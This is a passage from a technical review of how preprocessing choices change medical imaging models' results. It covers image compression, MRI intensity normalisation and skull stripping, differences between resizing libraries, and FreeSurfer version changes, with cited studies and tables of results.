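| 20:1 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.717 | 0.724 |
| 40:1 | 0.604 | 0.770 | 0.650 | 0.620 |
| 80:1 | 0.546 | 0.749 | 0.591 | 0.546 |

At 10:1 compression, all four networks had lost between 0.01 and 0.02, and the losses grew with further compression. The clearest result is that MobileNetV3 held up unusually well. SegFormer lost the most, and Ji and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks, which analyse an image starting from small neighbourhoods, withstand compression better than transformers. However, SegFormer was the only transformer tested, and the convolutional ResNet-50 ended at the same score.

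The slides came from a scanner whose file format normally uses JPEG, so the "lossless" images had probably been through lossy compression once already. If so, the experiment measured the effect of a second round of compression. The experiment also didn't test whether training on compressed slides would recover the lost accuracy.

Ji and colleagues review earlier pathology studies that found similar or higher limits on the compression ratio. *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* found stable results up to 10:1 on three tasks. A study of breast cancer in lymph nodes found stable results up to 24:1 and clear losses beyond 32:1.

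### What radiologists accept

National radiology societies set their limits on lossy compression by what human readers can see or diagnose. The table shows some of the maximum ratios that the European Society of Radiology collected in 2011.

| Image | UK | Canada, JPEG | Canada, JPEG 2000 | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiograph | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Mammogram | 20 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Head CT | 5 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
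| Chest CT | 5 | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| MRI | 5 | 24 | 24 | 7 |

Most of these ratios lie within the range where the CT and mammogram models above kept their accuracy. Kurmukov and colleagues also asked two radiologists to tell original images from compressed ones. The radiologists could not do so at ratios up to 5:1, became better at it at 10:1 and 20:1, and were almost always right at 50:1. The networks therefore kept their accuracy at some levels of compression that the radiologists could see.

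Compression limits set for human readers are not necessarily safe for every model. *Breaking Barriers in Emerging Biomedical Applications* notes that the Canadian research did not cover computer-aided diagnosis, and the European Society of Radiology mentions preliminary signs that compression significantly affects it. The society also advises against lossy compression in clinical trials that rely on measurements such as Hounsfield units. However, the German radiation protection commission, SSK, cites a British view that CT reconstruction kernels, the scanner settings that make images sharper or smoother, probably affect later processing more than compression does.

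The Royal College of Radiologists says that many of the international guidelines on lossy compression are out of date or withdrawn, and that their limits are inconsistent. The American College of Radiology sets no compression ratios and leaves the choice to the responsible physician. US regulators forbid lossy compression of mammograms for storage, transmission and final interpretation, even though the Korean networks tolerated a ratio of 1,000:1.

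### "Implicit data crimes"

In all these experiments, researchers judged the models against human labels, which compression doesn't change. But they judge models that reconstruct MRI images against reference images, which compression can change. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) showed that such models can look better than they are when researchers test them on processed public data.

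An MRI scanner measures the strengths of the wave patterns that make up an image, on a grid called k-space. To shorten a scan, the scanner can measure only part of the grid, and software reconstructs the rest. Raw k-space data are scarce, so researchers often take finished images from public databases, convert them back into k-space, delete some of the values and test how well an algorithm restores the image.

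JPEG compression makes a test of image reconstruction too easy when the same JPEG serves as the reference, because compression has already removed much of the fine detail that is hardest to reconstruct. In one example, compression at quality 75 lowered a network's measured error by 30%, although the reconstructions looked alike. At quality 20, the average error fell by between 15% and 67% across three reconstruction methods and several scan speeds.

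A second hidden step, zero-padding, has a similar effect. Many scanners enlarge images by surrounding the measured k-space with zeros. When k-space is rebuilt from such an image, the measured data lie in the centre, where common sampling patterns take the most values. With the grid doubled in each direction, a nominal 17% sample contained 24% or 38% of the measured data, depending on the pattern. Measured error fell by 26% to 42%.

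Shimron and colleagues then tested networks trained on processed data on processed and unprocessed images. Performance was up to 47% worse on unpadded images, and networks trained on JPEGs also did worse on uncompressed ones. Part of the padding gap arose because unpadded images were a harder test, since even networks trained without padding had an error of 0.0114 on them, compared with 0.0068 for networks trained and tested with padding. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap came from the mismatch between training and test images.

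The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) recommends training only on raw k-space data. It says developers who use synthetic data must test the model on real raw measurements.

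## How do intensity normalisation and skull stripping change what a brain MRI model sees?

Values in an ordinary MRI scan have no fixed meaning, unlike CT values, where 0 means water on any calibrated scanner. An MRI value depends on the head coil, the timing of the radio pulses, the receiver's amplification and the scaling that the manufacturer applies before storing the file, so white matter could be 300 on one scanner and 900 on another. Most pipelines therefore put every scan on a common scale, a step known as intensity normalisation. Many brain pipelines also strip the skull by setting every voxel outside the brain to 0. Each step can change the result of the other.

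*A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (Luu, Benedichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the median voxel values of scans from 14 public datasets. Some medians exceeded 300 in OASIS, a collection of scans from studies of ageing and dementia, but they clustered near 0 in BraTS, a long-running contest in outlining brain tumours. Luu and colleagues attribute the low values to normalisation, but skull stripping alone could explain them. BraTS scans come already stripped, on a 240 × 240 × 155 grid of 1 mm voxels, and a 1.4-litre brain fills only about 16% of that grid. If the median was calculated over the whole image, it is the value of a background voxel, which is 0 however the brain tissue is scaled.

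### Putting scans on a common scale

The z-score, a simple and very common method, subtracts the mean μ of the scan's values and divides by their standard deviation σ:

z = (v − μ) / σ

Percentile scaling uses two points near the ends of the range instead, often the 1st and 99th percentiles:

p = (v − P1) / (P99 − P1)

The software usually clips results below 0 or above 1, so a few extremely bright voxels can't compress the rest of the scale.

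White-matter-peak scaling divides by the most common value in white matter, which forms a peak in the histogram of brain tissue:

w = v / v_WM

White matter then comes out at about 1 in every scan. A related method, WhiteStripe, also uses normal-looking white matter as its reference.

Histogram matching can rescale different parts of the intensity range by different amounts. It uses several percentiles as landmarks, maps each one to a standard value learned from the training scans, and interpolates linearly between them. If the standard values for the 50th and 90th percentiles are 50 and 80, and those percentiles are 400 and 700 in a new scan, an intensity of 550 becomes 65. A large tumour or enlarged ventricles change the proportions of each tissue in the brain, which shifts the landmarks, so matching can change the brightness of healthy tissue too.

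The standard positions are part of the model's pipeline, like a CT window. Kondrateva, Druzhinina and colleagues (2022), in *Negligible effect of brain MRI data preprocessing for tumor segmentation*, estimated them from the training scans and applied them unchanged to the test scans. A hospital that estimated new ones from its own patients would create a preprocessing mismatch.

Some pipelines normalise intensity by dividing by a constant. In *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022) divided by 450, which brought the values to between 0 and 1. All their scans came from one scanner with one protocol. On a scanner where white matter has an intensity of 900, the same division would give it a value of 2.

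### Uneven brightness within a scan

MRI scans often get gradually brighter or darker from one side to the other because the magnetic field and the coil's sensitivity are uneven. This pattern is called the bias field. To a good approximation, each measured value is the true value multiplied by the field at that point. White matter with a true value of 100 then measures 80 where the field is 0.8 and 120 where it is 1.2. None of the scaling methods above can correct this, because they adjust each voxel by its value and ignore its position.

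N4, the usual program for correcting uneven brightness, estimates a smooth field and divides the image by it. In an example from Luu and colleagues, it reduced the variation in brightness relative to the mean from 0.207 to 0.163, with little change in the signal-to-noise ratio (6.87 before and 6.50 after). They used different settings for different types of MRI, such as stronger smoothing for one and a brain mask for another, so readers can't reproduce the result from a methods section that only names N4. They also warn that overcorrection can weaken lesion contrast.

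### One tissue, several normalised values

Two programs can use the same z-score formula and get different results if they calculate μ and σ from different voxels. Suppose half the voxels in a scan are background at 0, and the other half are brain with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The table shows two brain voxels, with values of 80 and 120. The third row adds padding until three-quarters of the scan is background. The last row is a head without skull stripping, in which half the voxels are background, a quarter are brain, and a quarter are other tissue. Scalp fat is bright on many MRI scans, so the other tissue is given a mean of 200, with a standard deviation of 50.

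| Voxels used for μ and σ | μ | σ | 80 becomes | 120 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 100 | 20 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Brain and background | 50 | 52 | 0.58 | 1.35 |
| Brain and extra background | 25 | 44 | 1.24 | 2.14 |
| Brain, background and other tissue | 75 | 87 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

The brain is the same in every row. Normalising over the whole volume instead of the brain makes both voxels brighter and cuts the difference between them from 2.0 to 0.77. If the deployed pipeline also skips stripping, the difference falls to 0.46. A model trained on brain-only values would then receive an image with less than a quarter of the contrast it was trained on.

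The background can differ even when both programs normalise over the brain alone. If a program applies the formula to the whole image, the background becomes (0 − 100) / 20 = −5. If it leaves the background at 0, the background has the same value as average brain tissue.

Percentile scaling also depends on whether the skull has been stripped. Suppose white matter has an intensity of 600 and the 99th percentile, which falls in the scalp fat, is 1000. White matter then scales to 0.60. After stripping, the 99th percentile might be 650, and the same white matter would scale to 0.92. Scaling to the white-matter peak is safer, provided the software looks for the peak only among brain voxels.

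Published descriptions often leave unclear which voxels were used. For one z-scored scan, Luu and colleagues report a minimum of 0, a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. No set of numbers can have all three, because if the minimum equals the mean, every value is the same and the standard deviation is 0. The figures may come from different sets of voxels.

### Where stripping tools cut

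Skull-stripping tools work in different ways. BET, a widely used older program, places a small sphere at the centre of the head and expands its surface until local brightness suggests the edge of the brain. HD-BET is a neural network trained on scans from many hospitals. SynthStrip is a neural network trained only on artificial images, made by assigning random brightness to maps of labelled anatomy. SynthStrip estimates each voxel's distance from the edge of the brain and keeps the voxels inside.

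In *SynthStrip*, Hoopes, Mora and colleagues (2022) compared their skull-stripping tool of the same name with six others on 598 images. BET did well on one set of standard adult scans, with a Dice overlap of 0.961, but scored only 0.658 on another, where its outline was on average 18.8 mm from the reference. The second set showed more of the neck and face, and BET often left large parts of them in. SynthStrip scored 0.970 and 0.978 on the same two sets. Its errors were mostly thin strips of extra tissue near the top of the brain or around the eye sockets. Another tool, ROBEX, tended to cut away cortex near the top of the head. Hoopes and colleagues were testing their own tool, but they made the reference masks by manually correcting a majority vote of the older tools, which if anything would favour the older tools.

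Small differences between masks add up over the whole surface of the brain. For a sphere of 1.2 litres, moving the boundary inward by 1 mm removes about 4.5% of the volume. The brain has more surface for its size than a sphere, so the real change would be larger. A model that relies on brain volume could misread this as shrinkage.

A skull-stripping mask can also score well overall and still remove part of the tumour. Pacheco, Cassia and Silva (2022), in *Towards fully automated deep-learning-based brain tumor segmentation*, show a patient for whom two tools produced different masks. The first mask had a Dice of 0.92 and left in a lot of skull and scalp, but the tumour outline still scored 0.80. The second mask had a higher Dice of 0.96, but it had removed part of the tumour, and the outline scored only 0.57.

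### The edge that stripping creates

In an unstripped T1-weighted scan, the cortex borders dark fluid, followed by dark bone and bright scalp. Stripping sets everything outside the brain mask to 0, so intensity drops suddenly at the mask's edge. The drop is small where the mask cuts through fluid and large where it cuts through cortex. Neural networks for images start with small filters that respond strongly to such edges, so the network can learn from the outline that the stripping tool produces.

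Tinauer and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish 128 patients with Alzheimer's disease from 290 healthy people, and drew heat maps of the voxels that contributed most to each decision. With unstripped scans in their original position, the most important voxels were in the scalp and skull. With stripped scans, the most important voxels were along the surface of the brain. The best network trained on stripped scans reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients and healthy people) of 82.1%, compared with 77.6% for the best one trained on unstripped scans. A simple statistical model that used only the volumes of the brain, grey matter and ventricles reached 82.0%.

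The researchers also trained networks on unstripped scans with a penalty for relying on voxels outside the brain. The best network reached 86.2% accuracy, and its most important voxels lay deep in the brain, near the ventricles. This method needs a brain mask only during training, so a hospital could use the finished network without running a stripping tool. The accuracy figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each network using the same held-out scans they used to report its performance.

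The surface of the brain carries real information about Alzheimer's disease, because the disease shrinks the cortex. But a skull-stripping tool may make different errors on shrunken brains than on healthy ones. The mask the network sees would then contain a clue to the diagnosis that comes partly from the software, and another tool might not reproduce that clue.

### Alzheimer's classification from black-and-white brains

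The same group tested the role of the outline more directly in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025). They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from ADNI, a large North American study of Alzheimer's disease. They prepared each scan in eight ways, either removing the skull or leaving it in, and either keeping the grey levels or reducing the scan to black and white at one of three thresholds (13.75%, 27.5% or 41.25% of the white-matter peak).

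They normalised each scan to the white-matter peak before applying the mask, so the brain tissue had the same values with and without stripping. A whole-volume z-score would have changed the scale between the two. For each of the eight inputs, they trained the same small network 30 times, using ten random splits of the people and three random starting points, and excluded the runs that failed to converge.

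The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The Graz columns come from the paper's supplement, in which Tinauer and colleagues tested the trained networks on 759 scans from two Austrian studies. Labelling everyone in that set healthy would give an accuracy of 53%.

| Input | ADNI, unstripped | ADNI, stripped | Graz, unstripped | Graz, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey levels | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
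| Black and white, 13.75% | 62.5 | 78.1 | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 72.7 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 52.2 |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78.0 | 81.6 | 69.5 | about 68 |

On ADNI scans, skull stripping raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Reducing the stripped scans to black and white then lowered it by at most 3.5 points, so the networks needed little more than shape. The lowest black-and-white threshold, which leaves nearly all the tissue inside the mask white, gave the heat maps most similar to those of the network trained on ordinary stripped scans. This suggests that the ordinary network also relied heavily on the brain's outline.

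Tinauer and colleagues call this shortcut learning, relying on a convenient cue instead of the signs of disease that doctors care about. The results only partly support this claim. A network given unstripped scans reduced to black and white at a 41.25% threshold also reached 78.0%, so it could learn nearly as much from shapes that no stripping tool had drawn. The highest threshold also preserves the outlines of the ventricles and the hippocampus, accepted signs of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers had also tuned the network's design on the stripped scans, which may have widened the gap between stripped and unstripped scans.

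### Why did accuracy fall on the Graz scans?

On the Graz scans, the network that used skull-stripped images lost about 9 points, while the one that used unstripped images performed about the same as before. Two of the black-and-white networks that used stripped images fell to 58.5% and 52.2%, close to chance. The same software preprocessed both sets of scans, so this was not strictly a preprocessing mismatch, although the stripping program may have cut the two sets differently.

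The researchers propose an offset in brain volume as the explanation. Skull stripping left systematically different numbers of voxels in the Graz and ADNI scans, whereas the counts were similar without it. A network that had learned to separate patients from healthy people partly by volume would apply the wrong volume threshold to the Graz scans.

This can't be the whole explanation, because two of the networks using unstripped black-and-white images also fell to near chance. The one at the 27.5% threshold dropped from 72.7% to 51.9%, although its voxel counts had not shifted. The threshold itself may be a cause, because a fixed percentage of the white-matter peak can pick out different tissue on different scanners. The brightness of grey matter and fluid relative to white matter depends on the scanner's pulse timing.

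The offset remains a plausible explanation for the scans with grey levels. In the 2022 study, networks trained on scans from Graz reached 82.1% with skull stripping and 77.6% without, so the Graz scans were not especially hard to classify. The networks trained on ADNI did 9 points worse than that with stripping and 5 points worse without. This comparison is rough because the studies used different normalisation and chose networks differently.

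The two networks also scored almost the same in Graz, at 72.9% and 72.3%, so stripping lost its advantage there but did not make the network worse than the unstripped one. A more direct test of the explanation would be to shrink or expand the masks of the ADNI test scans by one voxel and run the stripped network again. The patients and scanners would stay the same, so only the position of the edge could explain a change in accuracy.

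### Tumour studies with consistent preprocessing

Two studies from 2022 found that these steps made much less difference to outlining brain tumours. In the main comparisons of both studies, each network was trained and tested on scans prepared in the same way. Kondrateva and colleagues used three sets of scans, from 102 patients with glioblastoma, a fast-growing tumour (GBM); 180 patients with glioblastoma from a Moscow hospital (BGPD); and 38 patients with slower-growing tumours (LGG). The table shows nnU-Net's average Dice score and, in brackets, its average error in tumour volume in millilitres.

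| Preprocessing | GBM | BGPD | LGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common voxel size | 0.44 (63) | 0.36 (55) | 0.67 (34) |
| Resampled to 1 mm | 0.85 (14) | 0.74 (28) | 0.70 (32) |
| The same, with N4 | 0.82 (15) | 0.75 (27) | 0.67 (34) |
| The same, with histogram matching | 0.83 (14) | 0.75 (27) | 0.68 (42) |
| The same, with skull stripping | 0.87 (10) | 0.76 (26) | 0.77 (19) |

A common voxel size was essential in the two larger datasets. Neither N4 nor histogram matching significantly improved nnU-Net, and N4 made it significantly worse on GBM. N4 did improve a second network, UNETR, on BGPD, from 0.67 to 0.72, which Kondrateva and colleagues could not explain.

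The paper's title describes the effect of preprocessing as negligible, but that fits the brightness corrections better than skull stripping. On LGG, stripping raised the Dice score by 0.07 and cut the volume error from 32 to 19 ml, and both changes were statistically significant. The pipeline also z-scored each scan after stripping it. If the mean and standard deviation were calculated over the whole image, as the published formula implies, stripping changed the intensity scale of the brain tissue as well as removing the skull, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

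The scans came from several manufacturers and dozens of protocols, so they were a useful test of normalisation on varied data. But the researchers divided the scans by patient, not by hospital, so the training scans probably included many of the protocols in the test scans. The results therefore don't show which normalisation method would work best at a hospital whose scans weren't in the training data.

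Pacheco and colleagues trained nnU-Net on 167 patients and tested it on 76 others. A 3D network had almost the same Dice score when trained and tested on unstripped scans (0.815) as on scans stripped with manually corrected masks (0.817). A 2D network, which works slice by slice, did better with stripping, scoring 0.809 compared with 0.753 without it.

These findings are compatible with the Alzheimer's results. A tumour usually differs from the tissue around it, so a network can find it without using the outline of the brain. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the whole brain, and the outline is one place where the shrinkage is visible.

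### Careful masks in training, automatic masks in use

Pacheco and colleagues also ran an experiment much closer to a real deployment. BraTS supplies only stripped scans, and experts have corrected the masks by hand. A hospital using a network trained on these scans has to strip its own, usually without an expert to check the result. Luu and colleagues note that the documentation for public datasets often omits the stripping tool, so the hospital may not be able to choose the same one.

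The table shows the median Dice of two 3D networks trained on manually corrected masks and tested with various tools. One network was trained on data from 369 patients and the other on data from 167.

| Stripping of the test scans | 369 training patients | 167 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Manually corrected | 0.831 | 0.817 |
| HD-BET | 0.826 | 0.805 |
| HD-BET, fast setting | 0.818 | 0.804 |
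| BET with bias-field correction | 0.810 | 0.803 |
| BET | 0.777 | 0.638 |
| FreeSurfer | 0.696 | 0.628 |

HD-BET was almost as good as manual correction, while FreeSurfer's tool lowered the larger network's score by 0.135. The network trained on fewer patients was much more sensitive to ordinary BET, which lowered the score by 0.179 with 167 training patients and by 0.054 with 369.

Settings mattered as well as the choice of program. BET took about 2.5 seconds per patient in its ordinary mode and 179 seconds with bias-field correction. If a hospital switched to the ordinary mode to save time, it would still be using BET, but the larger network's score would fall from 0.810 to 0.777.

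Some of these losses would remain even after retraining, because no network can outline a tumour that the stripping tool has deleted. There was also a small error in the other direction, because in some patients the contest's own masks had cut away part of the tumour before experts drew the reference outlines. When HD-BET kept that part and the network marked it correctly, the scoring counted it as a mistake.

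Neither tumour study gave whole heads to a network trained on stripped brains, as would happen if a deployed pipeline skipped skull stripping. Such a test would also have to control the normalisation, because with a whole-volume z-score, adding the skull back would change the value of every brain voxel, as in the worked example. Normalising the stripped and unstripped scans over the brain alone would show how much of the loss in performance came from the skull itself.

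## Can a software update alone change a model's output?

A hospital can keep the same model, files and settings and still get different results after a software update. An instruction such as "decode the JPEG and resize it with bilinear interpolation" leaves many details to the library that carries it out. Libraries differ in those details, and a new release can change them.

An update can also affect how the computer runs the network, which can change a patient's result even when the input array stays the same.

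### How identical instructions give different numbers

In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) trace differences between JPEG decoders mainly to the cosine transform. A decoder has to reverse this transform to rebuild the image. This takes up most of the decoding time, so some libraries use a faster, slightly less accurate routine. If the exact routine gives 100.502 for a pixel and the fast one gives 100.498, the pixel rounds to 101 in one library and 100 in the other.

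*SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, describes a further source of differences in colour images. Some hardware decoders produce a format called NV12, which uses 12 bits per pixel instead of the usual 24. It keeps the brightness of every pixel but shares colour values between neighbours, so converting back to red, green and blue doesn't restore the original exactly. This could matter for pathology slides and photographs of the skin or retina, whereas greyscale radiographs have no colour detail to lose.

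Interpolation methods with the same name can also produce different results. Wang and colleagues shrank an artificial 6 × 6 image to 3 × 3 with nearest-neighbour interpolation in Pillow and OpenCV, two widely used image libraries. Pillow's result was entirely black and OpenCV's was entirely white. When an image shrinks by half, the centre of each new pixel falls exactly midway between original pixels, and the two libraries round in opposite directions.

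Real images rarely contain such patterns, so anti-aliasing usually matters more. Pillow always smooths an image when shrinking it with bilinear or cubic interpolation, but OpenCV's methods of the same names don't.

The number of resizing steps also matters. Shocher (2026) points out in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* that halving an image twice generally gives a different result from shrinking it to a quarter once. With smoothed bilinear interpolation, a bright line one pixel wide, close to the centre of a new pixel, keeps 22% of its contrast after one step and 19% after two. A pipeline that receives half-size copies from an archive would produce slightly fainter lines than one that starts from the originals, even if both use the same library.

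Two programs can also apply the same arithmetic in a different order. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) shows that Inception-v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, gives different results depending on whether the software normalises pixel values before or after changing their data type. For example, subtracting 128 from a pixel value of 100 and then dividing by 128 should give −0.22. If the software subtracts while the values are still unsigned 8-bit integers, 100 − 128 wraps around to 228, and the result is 1.78, which is brighter than white (0.99).

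### A changed default in torchvision

Version 0.17 of Torchvision, the image library for the deep learning framework PyTorch, changed how its resizing function treats tensors, PyTorch's own type of array. According to PyTorch, earlier versions always smoothed images supplied as Pillow objects but smoothed tensors only if the programmer asked. Version 0.17 made smoothing the default for both, so that they would be consistent.

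The effect of this update depends on how the developers trained their model. If they used Pillow images and the clinic's software uses tensors, the old default caused a mismatch and the update removes it. If both used tensors under the old default, the pipelines matched and the update introduces a mismatch. The line of code that calls the function is the same in both cases.

A user of the older software described the first of these situations in a forum thread, *Resize is not consistent with the new torchvision `read_image`*. The user's model had been trained on Pillow images and gave "weird" results on the coarser images produced by resizing tensors. The thread has no accuracy figures, so it shows only that the problem occurred in practice.

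### What *SysNoise* measured

*SysNoise* was the first systematic benchmark of such differences. Its researchers trained more than 20 networks with one set of software, then changed one component at a time during testing. For preprocessing, they compared four JPEG decoders, 11 resizing methods (six from Pillow and five from OpenCV) and a colour conversion. They also changed numerical precision and several operations inside or after the network.

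The table shows the loss in percentage points for four classifiers and one object detector. The classifiers are scored on accuracy and the detector on mean average precision, which measures how well it identifies and locates objects.

| Network | Original score | Decoder | Resizing: average / worst | Colour | All changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.39 | 0.98 | 0.75 / 1.69 | 0.09 | 3.95 |
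| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43 | 0.29 | 0.45 / 0.93 | 0.17 | 2.32 |
| Swin-Tiny | 81.32 | 0.18 | 0.42 / 1.76 | 1.21 | 4.93 |
| MCUNet | 63.40 | 0.41 | 4.02 / 9.31 | 0.20 | 9.97 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 (detector) | 37.36 | 0.02 | 1.12 / 3.15 | 0.10 | 10.67 |

The largest classification loss, 9.97 points, came from MCUNet, a tiny network for chips with 320 kilobytes of memory. Resizing caused most of it. Larger networks of the same design generally lost less than smaller ones.

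Most of the detector's 10.67-point loss was unrelated to preprocessing. The largest single causes included how the network handled the edges of its feature maps (3.14 points) and the formula that turned its output into boxes (2.39 points). The worst resizing method and the decoder and colour changes would together account for only about 3 points if their losses added up.

Networks that outline objects in street scenes lost at most 0.06 points from any preprocessing change to the decoder, resizing or colour. They lost between 2.7 and 4.7 points from changes to each of two operations inside the network. A parity test that compared only the input arrays would miss the changes that reduced these networks' scores most.

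Lower numerical precision had little effect in most cases. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers reduced the classifiers' performance by at most 0.05 points, and switching to 8-bit integers reduced it by at most 1.12. But testing each change separately can underestimate their combined effect. With ResNet-50, 8-bit integers reduced performance by 0.06 points on their own and by 1.09 once other changes were in place.

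### Why the choice of library matters

In a separate experiment, the *SysNoise* researchers trained a ResNet-50 on images that Pillow had resized with bilinear interpolation. Its accuracy was 76.6% with that method and 76.5% with Pillow's cubic method, but fell to 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear method and 74.1% with OpenCV's cubic method. Changing the library while keeping the method's name lowered accuracy more than switching from bilinear to cubic within Pillow, probably because Pillow smooths the image with these two methods and OpenCV doesn't. Accuracy was lower still, at 72.2%, with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method, which doesn't smooth. A paper that reports "bilinear interpolation" without naming the library leaves out a detail that can affect accuracy.

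The evidence on decoders is less consistent. Wang and colleagues compared Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg on a dataset they call ImageNet-S, and each network's accuracy varied by at most 0.04 points. With a fourth decoder, Nvidia's DALI, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.0 points higher. They describe the networks as trained on Pillow images, so DALI's higher accuracy is odd. However, several of the DALI scores are identical to those in *SysNoise*, whose classifiers were trained on DALI images. Both papers probably used the same networks, in which case DALI did best because it matched the training data.

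The two papers also disagree about FFmpeg. In *SysNoise*, a network trained on images decoded with Pillow lost 1.1 points when FFmpeg decoded the test images, but Wang and colleagues had not seen such a drop. Different releases or settings of FFmpeg could explain the disagreement, which would then be another example of a software difference changing a model's output.

### Training for unfamiliar software

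Varying the training images gave only limited protection. *SysNoise* tested several standard augmentation methods on ResNet-50, and they reduced the accuracy loss from unfamiliar decoders but not from unfamiliar resizing methods or lower precision. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist images altered to fool it, increased the accuracy loss for 80% of the changes tested.

Adapting the network during use did even worse. TENT, which adjusts a network to incoming images by making its predictions more confident, increased ResNet-50's loss after a change of decoder from 0.98 to 4.81 points. The researchers suggest that the adaptation does more harm than good because these changes are too small for it to correct.

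Choosing the resizing method at random for each training image worked much better. The resulting network scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six methods tested, whereas the network trained only on Pillow's bilinear method ranged from 72.1% to 76.6%. When the training and deployment software match, random selection lowers the score by a few tenths of a point at most. However, the mixed network was apparently trained on all six methods, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform with a library released later.

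All these tests used everyday photographs, and no comparable medical benchmark seems to exist. The effect could be larger or smaller in medical images. CT and MRI files often use lossless storage, so their pixel values don't depend on a JPEG decoder's cosine transform. But radiographs are often several thousand pixels wide and have to shrink much more than a typical photograph, so anti-aliasing matters more. The nearest medical result is the scaphoid study by Lin and colleagues, in which performance was worse on screenshots from one viewer than on images resized to the same width by ordinary means.

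### FreeSurfer: the same brains in different versions

The best medical evidence comes from FreeSurfer, a program that measures the volume of brain structures and the thickness of the cortex on MRI. In more than 30 stages, it corrects uneven brightness, removes the skull from the image and outlines the brain. Some models take FreeSurfer's measurements as input, which makes it part of their preprocessing pipeline.

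In *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version*, Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012) ran 30 brain scans through FreeSurfer versions 4.3.1, 4.5.0 and 5.0.0. Repeated runs on the same computer with the same software gave identical results, so the differences between versions were not random. Volumes differed by an average of 8.8% between version 5.0.0 and the earlier two, and cortical thickness by 2.8%. The largest average difference for any structure, 64%, was in the fifth ventricle, which is very small.

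The researchers did not test which stage caused the differences. The release notes for version 5.0.0 list changes to brightness correction and skull stripping, and the researchers expected these to be the main causes.

Changing only the computer or its operating system had about half as much effect as the change to FreeSurfer version 5.0.0. Macs running the same operating system gave identical results. Results differed between Mac OS X 10.5 and 10.6, but not between 10.6.4 and 10.6.5. They also differed between the Macs and a Hewlett-Packard workstation running Linux, but the Macs ran a 32-bit build of FreeSurfer and the workstation a 64-bit one, so the type of computer was not the only difference.

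Haddad, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multisite test–retest reliability and compatibility of brain metrics derived from FreeSurfer versions*, compared FreeSurfer versions 5.3, 6.0 and 7.1 on one operating system. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect and below 0.5 counts as poor. Agreement on total surface area was at least 0.96 between any two versions. Between versions 5.3 and 7.1, it was only 0.37 for the thickness of one part of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, and 0.34 for the volume of the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain.

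Agreement was much better between two scans of the same person processed with the same software version. In the main data, the agreement score for thickness was at least 0.71 in every region. So for some regions, a software update changed the measurement more than a second scan did.

Some of these changes were improvements. Haddad and colleagues checked the outlines by eye in 106 healthy people from UK Biobank, a large British study, and tested which regions of the cortex were thinner or thicker in older people.

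| | Version 5.3 | Version 6.0 | Version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pallidum outlined badly | 18.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Left putamen outlined badly | 14.2% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Regions whose thickness varied significantly with age | 43 | 32 | 29 |
| The same, in 69 people with no quality problems | 22 | 16 | 13 |

Version 5.3 made the most errors in the pallidum and putamen but yielded the most links between thickness and age. Nobody knows the true number of links, so these counts can't show which version measured thickness best. After the update, a model trained on the old measurements would receive inputs that don't match its training data, even where the new measurements are more accurate.

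### Brain age from two FreeSurfer versions

Brain-age models estimate a person's age from a brain scan, and researchers treat an estimate well above the real age as a possible sign of poor brain health. Korbmacher, Westlye and Maximov measured the brains of 4,395 people with FreeSurfer versions 5.3.0 and 7.4.1 in *FreeSurfer version-shuffling can enhance brain age predictions* (2024). They trained models on half the people and tested them on the other half. The table shows the mean absolute error in years for one split. They trained the mixed models on equal shares of data from both versions, and the errors for these models are averages over 1,000 random mixtures.

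| Training data | Tested on 5.3.0 | Tested on 7.4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 5.3.0 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Version 7.4.1 | 4.30 | 4.25 |
| Both versions | 4.17 | 4.32 |

The mismatch increased error more in one direction than the other. On data from version 7.4.1, the model trained on the older version had an error 0.44 years larger than the matched model's. In the reverse case, the difference was 0.13 years. Mixed training avoided most of this added error.

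On data from version 7.4.1, the average estimate from the model trained on 5.3.0 also differed from the matched model's by 1.41 years and from the mixed models' by 1.42 years. Individual patients' estimates could have shifted by more or less. The mismatch reversed the estimated difference between men and women, though the reversed difference was not statistically significant.

Korbmacher and colleagues' conclusion that version differences are negligible when averaged over 1,000 random splits is doubtful. On each test set, the models trained on version 5.3.0 have exactly the same average results as those trained on version 7.4.1, including the second decimal of a model-fit statistic and its spread across the splits. Separately trained models are unlikely to match so closely, so the rows for mismatched training and test versions may just repeat the matched ones.

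The benefit of mixed training doesn't depend on those averages, but it has other limits. The researchers mixed the versions at random and in equal shares. In a real archive, the version usually depends on the hospital or the date, so a model could treat a software change as a change in the patients. Training on a mix of existing versions also can't prepare a model for future versions.

### An update that helped some scans and harmed others

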